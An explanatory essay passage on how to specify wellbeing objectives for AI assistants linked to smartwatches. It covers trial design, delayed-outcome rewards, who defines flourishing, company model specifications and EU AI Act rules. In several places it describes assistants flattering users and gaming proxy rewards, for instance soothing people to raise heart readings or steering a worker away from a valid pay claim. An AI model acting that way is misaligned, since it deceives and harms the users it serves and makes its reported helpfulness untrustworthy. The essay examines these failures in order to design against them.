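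Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and information, not for company. Some said that during the ban they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Everyone knew how long they had given it up for, which may have affected their answers. In the two-week group, 42 percent of the written comments described little or no change in social life.

The ban had no significant effect on people's emotional state. Scoring an assistant on its users' mood would therefore not have revealed that it was making them lonelier. An AI companion can make people lonelier even if each conversation relieves loneliness, because the relief is immediate while the loss of calls and visits with other people builds up over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a similar path, in which sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people.

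### What is known about calm itself

Most of this evidence is about pleasing people rather than calming them. Cheng and colleagues measured people's judgements and intentions, and OpenAI trained a model on approval. The wellbeing score used by Luettgau and colleagues included arousal, but combined it with mood, anxiety, job satisfaction and many other things.

Kirk and colleagues had participants who discussed their emotional lives mark their valence and arousal on a grid before and after every conversation. Their arousal declined over the month whichever version of the assistant they talked to, yet their emotional health at the end was no better than that of people who had talked to the assistant once. This is slight evidence against the idea that lower arousal brings lasting benefit. But the measures were self-reported, and boredom may partly explain the decline, since participants also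 came to enjoy the friendly versions less.

The four-week study of the chatbot connected to Oura rings comes closest to a test with a wearable, but the researchers did not assign participants at random or reward the chatbot for making them physiologically calmer.

No one appears to have published a trial of an assistant trained to calm people that also measured how their lives went afterwards. Such a trial would randomly assign people to an assistant trained on heart rate variability, the same assistant trained to make people feel good, or the same assistant with its usual training. Comparing the first two would separate the effects of calm from those of pleasure. Everyone would wear the same model of watch and report their feelings a few times a day. Six months later, the researchers would ask people to rate their lives and find out what had happened with the problems they had brought to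 the assistant.

The trial would have to be large, because the effects found so far are small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

people in each. For a difference of 0.1, about the size of the initial effect of giving up AI on loneliness, that is 1,600 people per group, and for 0.05 it is 6,400. University researchers would find that expensive, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit them easily. If the people with the calming assistant turned out to have settled their disputes, seen their doctors and made their apologies as often as everyone else, much of the case against calm as an objective would collapse.

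## How to specify a wellbeing objective for an assistant

Companies are already connecting assistants to watches, and few will wait for a trial with thousands of people per group before deciding what the assistants should aim for. Training on people's preferences already gives an assistant an objective, even if the company puts off choosing one. Anderson and colleagues want companies to choose openly, by offering at least one opt-in mode that developers judge by what happens after the conversation. Anyone building such a mode has to decide what to measure, how long to wait before measuring it, who defines "better" and how much other people count. If the assistant can read a watch, they must also decide what the readings are for.

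### What to measure and how long to wait

| Measure | Delay | Who favours it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate variability after a reply | Minutes | Promoters of calming software | A poor guide to one person's feelings |
| Reported mood after a conversation | Minutes | People who think only feelings matter | Misses most of the moments that advice affects |
| Regret, clarity or progress towards a goal | Weeks or months | Anderson and colleagues | Many people won't answer |
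| What became of the problem | Months | People who think wellbeing depends on getting what one wants | Each kind of problem needs its own question |
| Life satisfaction | Months or years | Anderson and colleagues, for studies of whole groups | One conversation rarely changes it |

Regret is a better measure than mood for judging advice, but it can mislead in two ways. If an assistant persuades the underpaid worker that her payslips are probably fine, she may have no regrets three months later because she never found out what her employer owed her. She may also regret good advice if she files a strong claim and loses through bad luck. Asking what happened to the original problem helps with the first error, and averaging over many people helps with the second.

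Delayed answers are scarce, though perhaps less scarce than they sound. Suppose an assistant advises a million people a month on personal problems, 5 percent of them agree to a follow-up, and 40 percent of those answer it three months later. The developer gets 20,000 answers, which is far too few to score every reply but enough to compare two versions of the assistant. If about 60 percent of people have dealt with their problem by then, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points requires roughly

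*n* = 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.02² = 9,600

answers per version. A company could therefore train its assistant in the usual ways and use the delayed answers to decide which version to release.

Some critics object that follow-ups are too noisy to train on and invite surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and want it to be optional, minimal and private by design. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives, and that nobody outside the companies audits this. If an assistant is linked to a watch, the privacy objection applies more strongly to the watch, because a continuous record of a person's heartbeat reveals much more about her than one question after three months.

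### Training on results that arrive late

Companies may still want to use delayed results in training, because some harms come from a pattern of replies. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening, but after weeks of such answers the user may have avoided looking honestly at the relationship.

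They suggest several ways to train on longer periods. The least demanding is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these scores predict anything that matters. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out, preferring those that led to less regret.

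A method of intermediate cost uses a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. Developers then reward each reply for the change in the prediction. If Φ is the predicted chance of a good outcome, the extra reward is

Φ(after the reply) − Φ(before the reply)

Suppose the prediction is 0.30 when the worker describes her payslips, 0.50 after the first reply and 0.45 after the second, which ends the conversation. Three months later she reports that the advice served her well, which counts as 1. The assistant's reward is 0.20 for the first reply, −0.05 for the second and 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 when she reports back. These sum to 0.70, the actual outcome minus the opening prediction. The assistant can't change the opening prediction, so it gains nothing overall by inflating the prediction midway through the conversation.

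The guarantee depends on adding the real answer at the end. If a developer trains on the predictions alone, without waiting for that answer, the predictions become another proxy, and the assistant can learn to produce conversations that only look promising. The method also assumes that someone has already defined a good outcome. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that it helps assign credit to particular replies but does not help specify the objective.

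### Who decides what counts as better

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, addressed this question before these proposals appeared. Its chapter on wellbeing reviewed theories and measures of wellbeing and discussed the tension between users' immediate wants and their longer-term interests. Newer work concentrates on who should resolve that tension.

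In *Positive Alignment*, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues at institutions including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic argue that users and communities should define flourishing for themselves. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to help her live up to her own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. They compare consented guidance to hiring a lawyer, where the client relies on the lawyer's judgement but keeps the final decision. They don't think a system should satisfy every preference. They expect flourishing to include good feeling, fulfilled desires, relationships and virtues.

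Letting users define their own wellbeing prevents a developer from deciding that everyone should be calmer, but a user may still choose calm as an objective. A woman with agoraphobia might define a good life as one without panic, and an assistant could deliver that by helping her stay at home. Someone who has adapted to deprivation might ask for very little. An assistant that respects such a choice can still explain what the user may lose by it and ask again later, as a good lawyer would. A list of goods also gives the assistant little guidance when a peaceful evening conflicts with a difficult claim, so if the user doesn't rank the goods, the developer will do it for her.

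Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks a problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. Their answer to the charge of paternalism is that the user picks the role, can overrule the assistant or leave the role, and gets a short reason, based on her stated goals, whenever the assistant disagrees. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want outsiders to audit those too.

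Users' right to leave coach mode makes it acceptable but limits what it can do. People are most likely to leave just after hearing something unwelcome, and many prefer a sycophantic assistant. An optional mode may mainly attract people who already take criticism well. A user could agree in advance that coach mode will switch off only a day after she asks, though she would give up some of her freedom to override it.

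### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, it covers how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it wrote that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. An assistant that quietly tried to calm everyone would have such an agenda. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which aims to stop models from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

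Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes at length the character the company wants its models to have. They ask Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and to avoid both flattery and moralising. They accept reliance on Claude when the person would endorse it on reflection. That test distinguishes some cases that a heart monitor can't. Someone who asked for help falling asleep would endorse being calmed, but the worker who dropped her claim would not if she learned the amount.

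Both companies therefore ask for something much closer to Anderson's long-term objective than to a reward for calm. But writing down an aim doesn't ensure that training achieves it. Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs may not always match the ideals. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that product features such as selectable roles will keep conflicting with a model whose training rewards approval.

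### Other people's interests

A developer could have an assistant consider only the user's interests, weigh everyone's interests equally, or limit the harm it may help the user do to others. Considering only the user is the easiest to measure, and is roughly what companies do when they score each user's satisfaction. But it rewards an assistant for telling a man that his daughter won't mind if he misses her recital, even if she will. Equal weighting would appeal to a utilitarian, but few people would confide in an assistant that might sacrifice their interests for a stranger's.

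Anderson and colleagues favour limits on harm to others, damage to shared facts, and unfairness in which groups of users the assistant agrees with or criticises. A developer could test for one of these harms by describing a quarrel between two sisters to the assistant twice, once from each side. If it tells each sister that she did nothing wrong, at least one of the replies is flattery.

Some effects appear only across many users. If an assistant calms political anger in millions of people, reforms they would have pushed for might never happen, and no individual's answers to follow-up questions would show this. Developers would have to compare groups, for instance by checking whether users of one version vote or contact their representatives as often as users of another.

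### Four uses for a bodily signal

| Use | Example | Benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Reward the assistant when heart rate variability rises | A score after every reply | The assistant learns whatever raises the reading |
| Limit | Penalise it only when the reading leaves a set range | Less pressure towards extremes | Penalises useful agitation outside the range |
| Warning | Ask the user about an unusual pattern | Can catch something she has missed | False alarms |
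| Absent from training | Use readings only when the user wants them | Removes the incentive to manage her body | The developer has to find another measure |

Physiological calm is least defensible as a training target, because the assistant would be rewarded for soothing people even when they needed something else. Developers can leave the signal out of training and still use it as a warning, and they lose little by doing so.

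A warning should depend on something a watch measures reasonably well, such as sleep. Sleep is also relevant to one of the more serious harms linked to assistants. Anderson and colleagues describe a widely reported case in which a late-night chat grew into days of continuous use while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. They suggest that an assistant look for patterns such as lost sleep, repeated requests for reassurance and growing dependence. If it finds one, it should slow down, name the pattern and ask what the person wants. A watch could record lost sleep without anyone guessing the user's emotions.

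### Aiming for a range

Using the signal as a limit is an example of a bounded objective, which gives full marks anywhere inside a range and therefore no reason to push further. If *L* and *U* are the ends of the range, *H* is the reading and *H*₀ is the person's usual value, the reward could be

*r* = −max(0, *L* − *H*, *H* − *U*) / *H*₀

In the invented example, the underpaid worker's heart rate variability was 46 milliseconds after reply A, which only soothed her; 42 after reply B, which combined a breathing exercise with a draft claim; and 34 after reply C, which went straight to the claim. With a range of 36 to 60 and a usual value of 40, A and B both score 0 because they fall within the range, while C falls below it and scores −0.05. Training at the same strength as before (*β* = 0.05) now does much less damage.

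| Reward | A | B | C | Average back pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calm training | 10% | 30% | 60% | $1,044 |
| As much calm as possible | 70% | 29% | 1% | $498 |
| Calm within a range | 16% | 48% | 36% | $1,022 |

The average could not fall below $990 no matter how hard the developer trained, because A and B would keep their original ratio of one to three. Bounding the objective removes the incentive to choose the most soothing reply over a helpful one that is nearly as soothing.

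That protection depends on the assistant already being able to give a reply like B. If it could give only A and C, enough training would make it always give A, and the average would drop to $180. The range also doesn't make the reading a better sign of how she feels. Someone has to choose the ends of the range, and the research on heart rate variability doesn't show where they should be.

Noise brings back some of the original problem. If readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 6 milliseconds, they will fall below the range about 16 percent of the time after reply B and only 5 percent after reply A. The assistant then has a reason to soothe people more than the range requires, to keep their readings well above its lower edge.

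A target range also gives an assistant nothing to aim for once the user's calm is within it. Laukkonen and colleagues make this complaint about safety training in general. They think it leaves a large zone of behaviour that is "not-unsafe" but not directed at anyone's flourishing. A reward for keeping calm within a range would need at least a second objective, such as helping with what the user asked.

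### When calm is the right goal

Someone lying awake before an early shift may only want an assistant to help them calm down. The same may be true of a passenger who panics when her train stops in a tunnel, or a father who wants to cool off before he talks to his son. Each of them has asked to be calmer, and nothing important depends on their staying agitated for the next half hour. An assistant that analysed the causes of the father's anger instead would be putting its own idea of his wellbeing ahead of his request.

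An assistant with a fixed list of breathing and relaxation exercises can use readings from a person's watch to find out which ones slow their pulse. The risk of gaming the measure is small because there are only a few exercises, all harmless for most people, and the person can say whether the one they tried worked. The risk would be greater if the assistant could choose anything to say to them, because it would be searching over far more options.

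Longer-term results still matter. For insomnia, the developer should check after some weeks whether the user sleeps better and feels less tired. The assistant should avoid giving a sleep score each morning, since being told they slept badly makes people feel worse. For panic, success might mean that the user still takes the train. If the user needs the assistant's voice for every journey, it may have become reassurance that keeps the fear going, and the user's therapist may want them to travel without it.

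Slowing a person's pulse is the wrong goal when their symptoms could have a medical cause. Someone with new chest pain and shortness of breath may describe these symptoms as panic, but they need urgent medical help before a breathing exercise.

### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The Act's rules for these systems depend mainly on where people use them.

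| Use | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| At work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Elsewhere | High-risk, with duties such as risk management and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Elsewhere | Organisations using it must inform the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The amendment also exempts systems already on the market by December 2027 from these duties, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The duty to inform people is one of the transparency rules that kept their original date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

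The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a smart watch among their examples of high-risk systems. The watch uses signals such as voice and heart rate to monitor whether the wearer is sad, curious, happy or bored, and suggests ways to feel better, which makes it almost exactly the product at issue. The Commission considers it high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. A chatbot that works from text alone is not high-risk on this ground, but one that infers emotions from voice or video calls may be.

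The workplace ban matters because employers can get this technology in ordinary equipment. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* mentions earbuds, chest straps and headbands built into hard hats that measure heart rate variability and sweating. Lawmakers were concerned that employers have more power than workers and that the science is weak. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring for stress or burnout. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device. If the underpaid worker's employer had given her an assistant that inferred her anger from her pulse, that would probably have been illegal, even if the employer meant well.

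A developer might argue that calm is a physical state, like pain or fatigue, which the Act doesn't count as emotions. That argument could work for a device that only displays a pulse, but it is less convincing once the assistant treats the pulse as a sign of stress. The Commission wants regulators to interpret "emotions" broadly, and its guidance on the workplace ban treats stress detection as outside the exception. The Act also allows plenty of bad design. Outside work and education, a developer who met the high-risk duties could apparently still reward an assistant for keeping people calm.

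### A specification for an assistant linked to a watch

The specification below is for a general assistant whose user has chosen to share her watch data. Its objective is to help with what she came for, in a way she would still endorse when she knows how things turned out. The developer may use her readings to:

- answer her questions about them, with other explanations such as coffee, exercise or illness
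- choose from a fixed list of calming exercises when she has asked for one
- ask an open question, at most once a week, after several nights of unusually little sleep
- apply a limit that she has agreed with her doctor, such as a maximum heart rate during exercise

The developer may not:

- reward the model for changing her readings, or use them to pick which version to release
- let a reading change the facts, options or deadlines that the assistant gives her
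- let the assistant name her emotion from a reading or contradict her account of how she feels
- pass readings, or anything inferred from them, to an employer, school, insurer or advertiser
- connect the watch to an account that an employer or school provides

The second prohibition is the easiest to break by accident, but developers can test for violations. They would run each of a thousand conversations about real problems twice, once with calm readings and once with agitated ones. Reviewers who don't know which is which would then check that both versions contain the same substance. If the worker's pulse is racing, the assistant might use shorter sentences and offer a five-minute breathing exercise first, but it should still tell her how to add up the shortfall and how long she has to claim it.

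To check outcomes, the developer would invite users to join a study and randomly give half of them the assistant with watch data and half the same assistant without it. Participants who bring the assistant a problem would say in their own words what dealing with it would mean. Three months later, they would report whether they had dealt with it, whether they would want the same advice again, and how often they now see friends and family. Deciding to drop a claim would count as dealing with it if the participant knew roughly what they were owed. The developer would also report how many people in each half stopped using the assistant or never answered, because a version can look better when the people it failed are missing from the results.

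The developer should publish the standard for passing before the study starts. The version that uses watch data passes only if the results rule out a drop of more than two percentage points in the share of people who dealt with their problem. With 10,000 answers per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 points. If 60 percent succeed without watch data and 59.5 percent with it, the true drop is probably no larger than 1.9 points, and the version passes. If only 59 percent succeed with it, the drop could be 2.4 points, so the developer should disconnect the watch, even if the people who used it had slower pulses and left every conversation in a better mood.
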